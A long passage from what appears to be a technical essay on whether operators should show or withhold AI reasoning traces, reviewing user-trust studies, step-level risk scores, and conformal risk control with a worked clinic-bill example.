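The main objection to withholding doubtful reasoning is that users lose the evidence when they most need to check the answer. In Lena Hart's case, a good error score would flag the step that adds her credit instead of subtracting it, so the rule would hide the one line that shows her what went wrong.

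Lena can check the answer herself because she knows the prices and can subtract. Palod and colleagues chose hard problems to find out how explanations affect people who have no other way to check. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows how often they then correctly judged the AI's answer.

| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Full trace |
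|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% |

Beginners, who might seem the easiest to mislead, judged better with the trace, and only participants who thought they knew the answer did worse. These subgroups are small, and so is the study, so the differences may be due to chance. They do not show that an operator should hide traces from inexperienced users.

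For factual questions, a trace may contain nothing a reader can check. If it gives the population of Brazil as 213 million, the reader needs an outside source to confirm the number. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who had sources gave the right answer 60.1% of the time when they opened at least one link and 49.2% of the time when they opened none. Those who opened links may have been more careful, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link.

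Long traces present a different problem, since readers may be unable to find the information they need to check the answer, even when it is there. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, built an interface that divides a trace into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarises each phase, which users can open to read the original text. The researchers compared two layouts with plain text. Each of the 18 participants read three traces, one in each format.

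Participants understood the structured traces better. Their descriptions of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either layout and 1.0 with plain text. Their estimates of how much of the trace consisted of checking were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the layouts, although the layouts displayed the correct figure directly. One of the two layouts also significantly reduced perceived workload.

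Neither layout made people better at judging the answer. With plain text, 17 of the 18 judged it correctly, and with the two layouts 16 and 17 did. There was almost no room for improvement because the problems were easy. One was to find how many hair clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Participants could work that out without reading the trace.

Participants in the experiment by Felder and colleagues could check the answers themselves, whereas in the studies of false trust the exam problems were too hard for most people and the factual questions required outside information. The experiment is therefore no counterexample to those studies. The more relevant case for a release rule is a long trace on a difficult problem, where a user could check individual steps with some effort. A structured display might help there, but it might also make users more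 confident in reasoning they have not checked. Several participants in the experiment said that understanding the trace made them more confident.

### When showing the reasoning pays

Whether to show a trace depends on how it changes the acceptance of right and wrong answers, how likely the answer is to be right, and how much harm a wrong one does. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one costs c, and rejecting an answer is worth 0. If a user accepts a share R of right answers and a share W of wrong ones, the expected value per answer is

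p·R − (1 − p)·c·W

Showing the trace changes R by ΔR and W by ΔW, so it pays when

p·ΔR > (1 − p)·c·ΔW

Suppose a trace raises acceptance of right answers by 20 percentage points and of wrong answers by 30, so ΔR = 0.2 and ΔW = 0.3. At p = 0.8, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.06c, so showing the trace is worthwhile if c is below 2.67. At p = 0.5, it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.67, so the harm from accepting a wrong answer must be smaller than the benefit from accepting a right one.

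The next table compares this example with values from the experiments.

| What the operator adds | ΔR | ΔW | Pays at p = 0.5 if | Pays at p = 0.8 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the invented example | 0.200 | 0.300 | c < 0.67 | c < 2.67 |
| Explanation, factual questions | 0.110 | 0.046 | c < 2.4 | c < 9.6 |
| Explanation on top of sources | 0.065 | 0.087 | c < 0.75 | c < 3.0 |
| Full trace, exam problems | 0.146 | −0.002 | Always | Always |

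The last row shows how much the result depends on ΔW. When a trace helps readers reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones, showing it is worthwhile however likely the answer is to be wrong. But the exam study is too small to establish that ΔW is zero or less. If ΔW were 0.14, which is within the margin of error, showing the trace at p = 0.5 would be worthwhile only if c were below about 1. The figures for p = 0.8 also assume that people respond the same way to an AI that is usually right as to one that is wrong half the time, which neither study tested.

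When ΔR and ΔW are both positive, the inequality gives a threshold for the release rule. If the risk score is the probability that the answer is wrong, the operator should show the trace when the score is below

λ = ΔR / (ΔR + c·ΔW)

With the invented values, λ is 0.25 when c = 2 and about 0.06 when c = 10. So the operator should withhold more traces when a wrong answer does more harm.

The opposite can be true when the trace contains a mistake that readers notice. Suppose that seeing the trace lowers their acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for right answers and 30 points for wrong ones. Showing it is then better than hiding it at p = 0.5 if c is above 0.33, and at p = 0.8 if c is above 1.33. Here, higher stakes are a reason to show doubtful reasoning, because avoiding harmful wrong answers matters more than losing some right ones.

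A rule based only on the probability of a wrong answer ignores whether readers would notice a flaw in the reasoning. Two traces may have the same risk score even though most readers would spot the contradiction in one and overlook a missing step in the other. Showing the first could reduce false trust, while showing the second could increase it. To choose correctly, the operator would also need to estimate how a trace affects readers, based on readers who resemble its actual users.

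The inequality also leaves out the time people spend reading and anything they learn from it. An operator may have better options than showing or hiding the trace. In the exam study, showing arguments for and against an answer raised acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by the same amount. But the case against an answer may be weak. In the paper's example, where the AI has evaluated an integral correctly, the arguments against the answer mostly list mistakes someone could have made.

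### An early experiment on showing or suppressing uncertainty

In *Show or Suppress?* (2021), Wang, Zhang and Lim studied a similar choice before reasoning models existed. Participants accepted or rejected wines using a quality score from a machine-learning system. An explanation showed how many points each of five chemical measurements added to or subtracted from the score. Some measurements were uncertain, so their points were too.

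One version of the explanation showed the uncertainty in the measurements. Another suppressed it by reducing the points for uncertain measurements and giving more weight to the others. Users of the second version knew about the adjustment and could hover over the chart to see the original points. The analysis covered 131 people, each of whom judged 15 wines with each of two versions.

Showing the uncertainty slowed people by 19.7% compared with an ordinary explanation and didn't improve their decisions. Suppressing it raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to about 13.9 out of 15. Trust in the system also rose, from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree".

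This is limited support for withholding doubtful reasoning, because the researchers made sure that the system's estimates were good for every wine, so more trust could hardly do any harm. The experiment gives an idea of ΔR but none of ΔW, which decides whether withholding is worthwhile. Suppression also left users with a complete explanation and access to the original, whereas withholding a trace leaves them with neither.

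Interviews with 12 other people revealed a drawback of suppression. For one wine, it changed the points for alcohol from −6.1 to −0.1. One participant noticed that the alcohol reading was still far from that of a good wine, so the adjusted explanation no longer matched what she had learned about wine. Another participant found a version that showed the remaining uncertainty more helpful, but trusted it less because he now knew the system could be inaccurate. His lower trust may have been the better judgement, so a higher trust rating alone is poor evidence that a way of presenting reasoning works.

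### What users infer from a missing trace

A user who knows the release rule can infer from a missing trace that the operator's software estimated a high risk. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 answers are right, and that the operator withholds the trace for 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Of the 180 answers without a trace, 80 are right and 100 are wrong. The probability that an answer is right is therefore 80% overall, 44% when the trace is withheld and 88% when it is shown.

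This information can be useful. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good. A user who accepts all 1,000 answers then gets a net benefit of 800 − 2 × 200 = 400, while a user who accepts only the answers that come with traces gets 720 − 2 × 100 = 520. But the operator could give the same information by showing every trace and adding a warning to the 180 doubtful ones. The user could then read those traces and perhaps identify some of the 80 right answers among them.

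The reasoning might persuade some users to ignore a warning. But the experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that people do respond to warnings, since a single sentence of doubt lowered acceptance from 91% to 84%. That sentence had nothing to do with the quality of the rationale, so an operator would have to make sure that its warnings were accurate.

Users may draw conclusions from missing reasoning even if nobody has told them about a rule for when it is shown. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, and 29 wrote the same about missing sources. The researchers had decided at random which answers would come with explanations or sources, so their absence was no evidence that an answer was wrong.

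A withheld trace is a less reliable sign of a wrong answer when the rule covers several faults. Suppose the clinic's software also withholds 10% of the remaining traces because they contain private data, whether or not the answer is right. It then withholds 262 traces, 58% of which come with right answers. Lena might doubt a correct bill because the software withheld a trace that mentioned Tom Hart. The clinic could tell her that it withheld the trace for privacy reasons, but she would then know that the model had read someone else's records.

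Users cannot tell from a risk signal alone, even an accurate one, which of the doubtful answers to reject. According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that displaying a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions. People could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model's confidence was the same. A missing trace is less informative than a confidence score because it shows only whether the answer is above or below a threshold. To find the 80 right answers among the 180 without traces, a user would need something to check them against, such as a source, their own knowledge or the reasoning itself.

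## Scores that estimate the risk of a trace

Showing a trace only when its risk score is below ΔR / (ΔR + c·ΔW) makes sense if the score is close to the real probability of a wrong answer. The scores available to an operator often measure something else, such as how predictable the text was or the level of confidence stated in the model's output.

### Six ways to score one step

Step 4 of Lena Hart's trace adds a credit instead of subtracting it: "She has a £12 credit, so the bill is £108 + £12 = £120". The scores below for this step are hypothetical.

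Token likelihood uses the probabilities that the model computed as it wrote. For a step s with tokens z₁ to zₙ, the average surprise is

NLL(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(zᵢ | everything before zᵢ)

Suppose the step has 20 tokens, and the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.6 and every other token 0.98. The average surprise is 0.045, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.96, so the average barely shows that one token was doubtful. Entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. If the alternative to the plus sign was a minus sign with probability 0.4, the entropy at that point is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options. An operator could use the highest entropy in the step instead of an average, but this would also flag harmless choices of wording. *STEP* (2026) also points out that a model can give high probability to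 a fluent but wrong answer.

Another approach is to run the model several times and measure how much its answers vary. The software could keep steps 1 to 3, let the model finish the problem ten times, and group the answers by meaning, so that "£96" and "ninety-six pounds" count as the same. If seven runs end at £96 and three at £120, the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy, is 0.61. It would also be 0.61 if seven runs ended at £120 and three at £96, so the operator needs to know which group the trace belongs to. The timing of the sampling also matters. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes a method that samples five answers after every step. After step 4, the wrong sum is already in the context, so all five answers might be £120, giving an entropy of zero.

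The operator can also ask the model how confident it is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), the model gives two confidence percentages after each step, one for the step itself and one for everything so far. The two should differ at step 5, "She owes £120", which follows correctly from a wrong step. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the model instead rates its confidence in the answer from 1 to 5, so the operator has very few thresholds to choose from.

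A process reward model is a separate model trained to judge single steps, using steps that people or programs have labelled. Cheung and colleagues define a step's risk as 1 minus the model's probability that the step is correct, so a probability of 0.20 for step 4 becomes a risk of 0.80. They compared this score with random numbers, surface features such as step length and punctuation, and a combination of surface features, likelihood, confidence and activations. Scores based on the process reward model did best, though on one dataset the researchers chose a version that also included the other features.

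Probes estimate risk from the activations of the model that wrote the trace. *TrajSelector* (2025) splits a trace at blank lines, takes the activations at the last token of each step, and feeds them to a scoring model that returns a number between 0 and 1. A probe can need very little compute. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), a two-layer network trained on 10,000 automatically checked traces outperformed a seven-billion-parameter process reward model at choosing among 64 attempts at a problem. On one set of competition problems, votes weighted by the probe were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the reward model. This shows that the probe can recognise good traces, but not that it would flag step 4.

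Content classifiers detect harm rather than mistakes. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) get a score by writing the start of the classifier's reply and reading the probabilities that the next token is "Safe" or "Unsafe". If these are 0.93 and 0.02 for step 4, the risk is 0.02 / (0.93 + 0.02), or about 0.02. This is consistent with the reward model's 0.80, because a wrong sum on a physiotherapy bill is not dangerous.

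### Calibration and ranking

A risk score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies. For example, 20% of the steps that score 0.2 should be faulty. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts cases into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps between score and frequency:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |mean score in group g − share of faulty cases in group g|

Here n_g is the number of cases in group g and n is the total.

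AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks steps by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose two of ten steps are faulty:

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| The two faulty steps | 0.20 | 0.99 |
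| The eight sound steps | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| ECE (one group per distinct score) | 0 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which steps to withhold. Score B's values make no sense as probabilities, yet a threshold of 0.95 perfectly separates the steps to withhold from the rest. An operator can find that threshold using labelled traces, so a simple release rule depends more on how well the score ranks steps than on its calibration. Calibration matters when the operator puts the score into a formula that weighs harm against benefit, or shows it to users as a probability.

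The scores in one arithmetic trace from the paper by Cheung and colleagues resemble score B. Three correct steps score between 0.92 and 0.96, while the first wrong step, which multiplies by 9 one time too many, scores 0.997. Read as probabilities of error, these scores would mean that all four steps were almost certainly wrong, but the calibrated threshold of 0.995 still separates the correct steps from the wrong one.

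A good AUROC can be misleading too. A score that was high for every step of a hard problem and low for every step of an easy one could do well on a mixed test set without distinguishing step 4 from the rest of Lena's trace. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with answers, where well-calibrated methods often distinguish poorly between right and wrong answers to the same question. AUROC also doesn't reliably predict how much of a trace a rule can release.

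### Uncertainty and danger

A model can be unsure about something harmless and sure about something harmful:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | The model hesitates between "comes to" and "adds up to" | The model isn't sure whether the user wants to mix two cleaning products, and assumes so |
| Confident | "Three sessions at £40 come to £120" | The model copies Tom Hart's diagnosis from his record |

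Entropy identifies the top row, but a rule meant to prevent harm has to identify the right-hand column. Copied private data may be especially hard to detect with entropy, because once the model has started copying Tom's record, the next word is easy to predict from the input.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, address this problem with SAFE-PRO, a system for models that handle both images and text. In one example, a user sends a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Either product is fine alone, but mixing them releases chlorine gas, so the model should ask which the user means to use. SAFE-PRO decides when to ask by scoring each reasoning step:

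u(s) = α·PE(s) + β·R(s)

PE is predictive entropy, which the system approximates by rescaling the tokens' average surprise to between 0 and 1. R is a probe's estimate of the probability that the step is leading to an unsafe reply. By default, α and β are both 0.5, and the model asks a question when u reaches 0.65.

Cai and colleagues trained the probe on pairs of continuations from the same point, one safe and one unsafe, and labelled every step of the unsafe one as unsafe. On new examples, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.612 for entropy. Some steps labelled unsafe were harmless in themselves, so R measures where the reasoning is heading. A release rule would need labels for what the text itself reveals.

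The next table compares versions of SAFE-PRO. Unsafe replies are a percentage of dialogues in which a simulated user had a dangerous intention.

| Signal | Unsafe replies | Questions per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 30.82% | 2.05 |
| Risk only | 21.45% | 0.48 |
| Both | 15.83% | 0.62 |

With entropy alone, the model asked more than three times as many questions as with entropy and the risk score together, and still gave nearly twice as many unsafe replies. Adding entropy to the risk score also helped, perhaps because the test consisted of ambiguous requests, where uncertainty is a reason to ask a question. Entropy may help less in deciding whether to show a finished trace.

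Even the combined score misses confident unsafe steps. If R is 0.95 and PE is 0.05, then u is only 0.50. At the default settings, a step with the highest possible risk triggers a question only if PE is at least 0.3. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and derive a condition that would prevent it. If the probe's estimate is never off by more than ε, the system catches every step whose probability of causing harm is at least ρ, as long as the threshold is no higher than β(ρ − ε). With β = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the highest such threshold is 0.375. But at this threshold, a step with no risk would also trigger a question if PE were 0.75. The limit on ε is also hard to verify, because the probe's measured ECE of 0.046 is only an average. Separate thresholds for uncertainty and danger would avoid the problem, as they do for errors and private data.

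### How reliable the scores are

Token likelihood becomes less reliable as a trace goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of token likelihood rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. A single threshold may therefore be too strict at one stage of a trace and too lenient at another.

Outsiders generally can't see the token probabilities or activations of commercial reasoning models, so Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied stated confidence in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, and found that the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They then varied how long o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered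 ECE by 5.5%. But on questions that the models got wrong at every length, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so longer reasoning had made the models more confident in their mistakes.

Some reasoning is still better than none. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. When the model answered immediately, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100–500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, which was still much too high, while confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%. These results are compatible with those of Mei and colleagues, who compared longer with shorter reasoning and measured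 calibration instead of ranking.

On factual questions, reasoning improved the ranking without making the answers more accurate. Podolak and Verma think this is because the model considers alternatives as it reasons. A second model that read only the trace could estimate nearly the same confidence, so an operator may be able to get this score without access to the first model's internals. Asking a model to look for flaws in a finished trace is less dependable. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, it improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude.

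Training can reduce overconfidence. In Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a model that states confidence p receives a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of a right answer is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

This is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

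Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earned −2 without a marker and 0 with one. Under these rewards, using the marker earns more points on average when the chance of a right answer is below about 57%. On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. A system that combined the marker with a probe flagged 88.2% of wrong answers on the development set. However, the reward did not depend on whether the marker appeared at the faulty step.

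For content classifiers, good average performance can hide poor performance at the threshold an operator needs. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning before giving a verdict generally made classifiers more accurate. But when they set the threshold so that a fine-tuned Llama model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A threshold high enough to avoid such mistakes also misses many unsafe texts.

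Stated confidence did even worse at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts with the probabilities of the labels, but 10.0% with its stated confidence. On several datasets, stated confidence caught none. Chegini and colleagues suggest that this is because stated confidence takes only a few distinct values. If a model labels 3% of safe texts unsafe with 100% confidence, no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

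Reasoning sometimes helps at strict limits, too. In a test of whether answers about Covid were faithful to their sources, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the two scores raised the share caught to 79.2%.

A 1% limit on false alarms suits an operator that wants to withhold very little harmless text, but Lena's clinic can accept many false alarms and hardly any missed diagnoses. Classifiers that reason do relatively better when more false alarms are acceptable, so one might suit the clinic. But Chegini and colleagues tested them on prompts and answers, so the clinic would have to test them on traces.

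### From step scores to a trace score

An operator has to combine the step scores to decide whether to show a whole trace. Suppose the error scores for Lena's five steps are 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.80 and 0.10. The table shows several ways to combine them and what happens if the model adds 45 sound steps at the end, each scoring 0.02.

| Method | Five steps | Fifty steps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
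| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 | How many steps are doubtful |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.04 | One bad step in a long trace |
| Chance of at least one fault | 0.84 | 0.93 | Whether the risk comes from one bad step or many slightly doubtful ones |
| Last step | 0.10 | 0.02 | Everything before the last step |
| First crossing of 0.5 | Step 4 | Step 4 | Everything after the crossing |

The chance of at least one fault in a trace is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_T), where r₁ to r_T are the step scores, but only if the scores are calibrated and the faults are independent. Independence is unlikely when one mistake leads to another.

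Researchers have mostly compared such methods by using them to choose the best of several solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, which corresponds to the maximum risk because these scores measure correctness. The paper still uses the minimum by default because a single error can invalidate a proof. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), the position of the first error gave roughly the same results as the geometric mean. However, choosing among solutions to the same problem only requires ranking them, while a release rule has to apply one threshold to traces of very different lengths.

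The maximum suits faults where one step causes all the harm, such as a leaked diagnosis, but it makes sound traces more likely to be withheld the longer they are. Suppose each sound step has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, independently of the others. The rule would then withhold about 5% of sound five-step traces and 39% of sound fifty-step traces. Cutting the trace at the first crossing keeps the steps before a false alarm, but a false alarm in step 2 would leave only one step.

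All of these methods can miss a danger that arises only from several steps together. In the cleaning example, one step might say how much bleach to use and another how much toilet cleaner. A classifier that reads each step separately could rate both as safe, and combining the two low scores would not reveal the danger. SAFE-PRO's probe has a better chance of catching it, because the activations at the end of each step also depend on all the earlier text.

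## Turning a score into a statistical guarantee

An operator can choose a threshold for a risk score by taking traces that people have already checked and counting the faulty ones each threshold would let through. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that a limit on failures also holds for unchecked traces.

### The rule and its proof

Suppose a release rule shows a trace whenever its score is at or below λ. For a yes-or-no fault, such as a wrong step, define the loss on a trace τ as

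L_λ(τ) = 1 if τ is faulty and its score is at most λ, and 0 otherwise

Raising λ can add traces to those shown but never removes any, so the loss on a given trace can go from 0 to 1 but never back.

Let F(λ) be the number of calibration traces, out of n, with a loss of 1. The operator picks the largest λ for which

(1 + F(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and shows nothing if no λ qualifies. Cheung and colleagues use this version to decide how much of a trace to keep. It is a special case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved for any loss that has a maximum B and moves in only one direction as λ changes. In the general formula, B replaces the 1 in the numerator.

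The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new trace is at most α, provided the new trace is exchangeable with the calibration traces. With a yes-or-no loss, the expected loss is the probability that the new trace is both faulty and shown. The proof has four steps:

1. Add the new trace to the calibration set and imagine knowing whether it is faulty. Let λ* be the largest threshold at which no more than α(n + 1) of these n + 1 traces are faulty and shown, or "show nothing" if there is no such threshold. The operator can't calculate λ*, but the proof only needs it to exist.
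2. The new trace can add at most one failure to F(λ). Any threshold that satisfies the operator's rule therefore also satisfies the condition for λ*, so the operator's threshold is no higher than λ*.
3. Since the loss never falls as λ rises, the loss on the new trace at the operator's threshold is no greater than its loss at λ*.
4. λ* depends on which n + 1 traces are in the pool, but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new trace is equally likely to be any of them. At most α(n + 1) of them fail at λ*, so the probability that the new trace fails is at most α.

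The +1 in the numerator allows for the new trace being a failure. Without it, the failure rate can far exceed the target when the calibration set is small. Suppose 30% of all traces are faulty and the operator has checked only one. There is a 70% chance that this trace is sound, in which case no threshold has any observed failures, so the operator shows everything and 30% of new traces fail. This case alone adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% to the overall failure rate, whatever the target. The corrected rule would show nothing for any target below 50%, because its risk estimate would be (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

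The correction also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even with no failures, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so a target of 5% requires at least 19 traces and a target of one in a thousand requires at least 999.

The proof does not require a good score. With a poor score, the operator can still stay within the same limit, but has to withhold more traces.

### An example with 199 traces

The following numbers are invented. Staff at Lena Hart's clinic check 199 old traces and find a wrong step in 45. The clinic wants at most 5% of its traces to be both faulty and shown. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the rule requires 1 + F(λ) ≤ 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold can let through at most 9 of the 45 faulty traces.

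| λ | Traces shown | Release rate | Faulty and shown | (1 + F(λ))/200 | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 30% | 2 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 96 | 48% | 5 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 124 | 62% | 9 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 150 | 75% | 14 | 0.075 | No |

The clinic picks 0.30, the highest threshold that qualifies, and shows about 62% of its traces.

With a finer grid, the clinic could raise λ until just before a tenth faulty trace would be shown. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) states this rule for answers. Under it, the clinic would show only traces that score below the tenth-lowest score among the faulty calibration traces. If the calibration set contained fewer than ten faulty traces, the clinic could show every trace.

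This version also makes the guarantee easier to picture. If we add the new trace to the pool and rank all the faulty traces by score, then, assuming no ties, the new trace fails only if it is one of the ten lowest. It is equally likely to be any of the 200 traces in the pool, so the chance of this is exactly 5% (10/200) as long as the pool contains at least ten faulty traces. The rule is therefore not much more cautious than necessary.

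The +1 makes no difference to the clinic's limit, because 5% of 199 is 9.95, so an uncorrected rule would also allow only 9 failures. With 200 traces, the uncorrected rule would allow 10, and the expected failure rate could reach 11/201, or about 5.5%.

### Joint risk and selective risk

The 5% in this guarantee is a share of all traces, including those that the clinic withholds. This is the joint risk. Users only see the traces that the clinic shows, so they may care more about the selective risk, which is the share of those traces that are faulty. The release rate connects the two:

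selective risk = joint risk / release rate

At λ = 0.30, 9 of the 124 traces shown are faulty, so the selective risk on the calibration set is 7.3%.

With a worse score, the clinic could meet the same guarantee while a much larger share of the traces it shows are faulty. Suppose it switches to a score for which 9 of the first 40 traces shown are faulty. The joint risk still meets its target, but 22.5% of the traces users see are faulty. Of all 199 traces, 45 (22.6%) are faulty, so the clinic could do about as well by showing 40 at random.

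Gu and colleagues give a condition for avoiding this. Withholding improves the quality of the remaining cases only if the threshold keeps a larger share of the good cases than of the bad ones. The clinic's first score meets this condition at λ = 0.30, where it keeps 75% of the sound traces and 20% of the faulty ones. The second score does not, because it keeps 20% of each.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu and colleagues) applies conformal risk control to answers, not traces. The system samples 16 traces, takes a weighted vote over their answers, and abstains if the winning answer's share is too low. The method controls the confident-error rate, the probability that the system answers and is wrong. This is a joint risk, like the probability that a trace is shown and is faulty. The next table gives results for a 5% target with 200 calibration problems, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. MATH-Hard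 contains the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K contains school-maths problems.

| Problems and model | Accuracy if it always answers | Problems answered | Joint risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 45% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.0% | 63% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 77% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 87.4% | 80% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
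| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 88.3% | 86% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

The joint risk was at or below 5% in every row, while the selective risk was nearly twice the target on the hardest problems. The system answered less than half of these problems, so its errors made up a larger share of the answers it gave.

Gu and colleagues also tested the rule without the +1. Its joint risk was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points higher in these five cases and exceeded 5% in three of them. This fits the theory, which predicts a difference of about half a point for 200 calibration problems. With a target of 10%, the rule with the +1 still had an average joint risk of 10.7% in one case. Gu and colleagues attribute such gaps to variation between splits.

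Chen and Li found a wider gap between the two kinds of risk. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer within a limit of about 4,000 tokens, then withheld answers if the model gave too low a probability to their least predictable tokens. On a hard set of maths problems, this cut wrong answers from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, within the target of 6.5%. But the system answered only about 17% of the problems correctly, so roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

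Whether joint or selective risk matters more depends on the type of fault. If a leaked diagnosis does the same damage regardless of how many harmless traces the clinic shows, joint risk is the natural measure, because bounding it limits the total number of leaks. For false trust, selective risk may be more relevant, because a user deciding whether to rely on a trace needs to know how often traces like it are wrong.

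### Averages over calibration sets

The guarantee of conformal risk control is an average over both the new case and the calibration data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many clinics each checked 199 traces of their own and followed the rule, the joint risk would average at most 5% across the clinics. A clinic whose calibration set contained unusually few low-scoring faults by chance would choose too high a threshold, and its risk could exceed 5% for as long as it used that threshold.

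*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains that the error rate of conformal prediction, a related method that outputs sets of possible answers, varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution. The same calculation applies to the version of the rule that stops just before the tenth faulty trace, if the traces are independent and their scores have no ties. The clinic's true joint risk then follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. It would lie between about 2.7% and 7.8% for nine out of ten calibration sets, and above 5% for about 46% of them.

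A larger calibration set narrows this range. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which typically keeps the error rate between 8% and 12% when the target is 10%.

Alternatively, the operator can ask for a guarantee with high probability. It chooses a second number, δ, and requires that

P(true risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over calibration sets. With δ = 0.10, at most one clinic in ten would end up with a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target. The remaining uncertainty is only about whether the calibration set was misleading. Even when the guarantee holds, up to 5% of traces may be faulty and shown.

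Suppose a threshold has a true joint risk of exactly 5%. The chance of counting 5 or fewer failures among 199 independent traces is then 6.4%, and the chance of counting 6 or fewer is 12.7%. With δ = 0.10, the clinic may therefore let through at most 5 faulty traces instead of 9. It would have to lower λ from 0.30 to 0.20, which would reduce the release rate from 62% to 48%.

### Why selective risk needs a different method

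If the clinic wants to limit the share of faulty traces among those it shows, it can't simply put that share into the original rule, because this selective risk can go up or down as λ rises. Suppose the ten traces with the lowest scores include two faulty ones, and the next fifty include one. Showing ten traces gives a selective risk of 20%, but showing all sixty gives 5%.

This breaks the third step of the proof, which assumes that lowering the threshold never increases the risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that go up and down as the threshold falls, and for which their rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

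It is possible to write selective risk as an average loss, as Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, does for answers. Give each withheld trace a loss of α, each sound trace that the rule shows a loss of 0, and each faulty trace that it shows a loss of 1. The average loss is then

P(faulty and shown) − α·P(shown) + α

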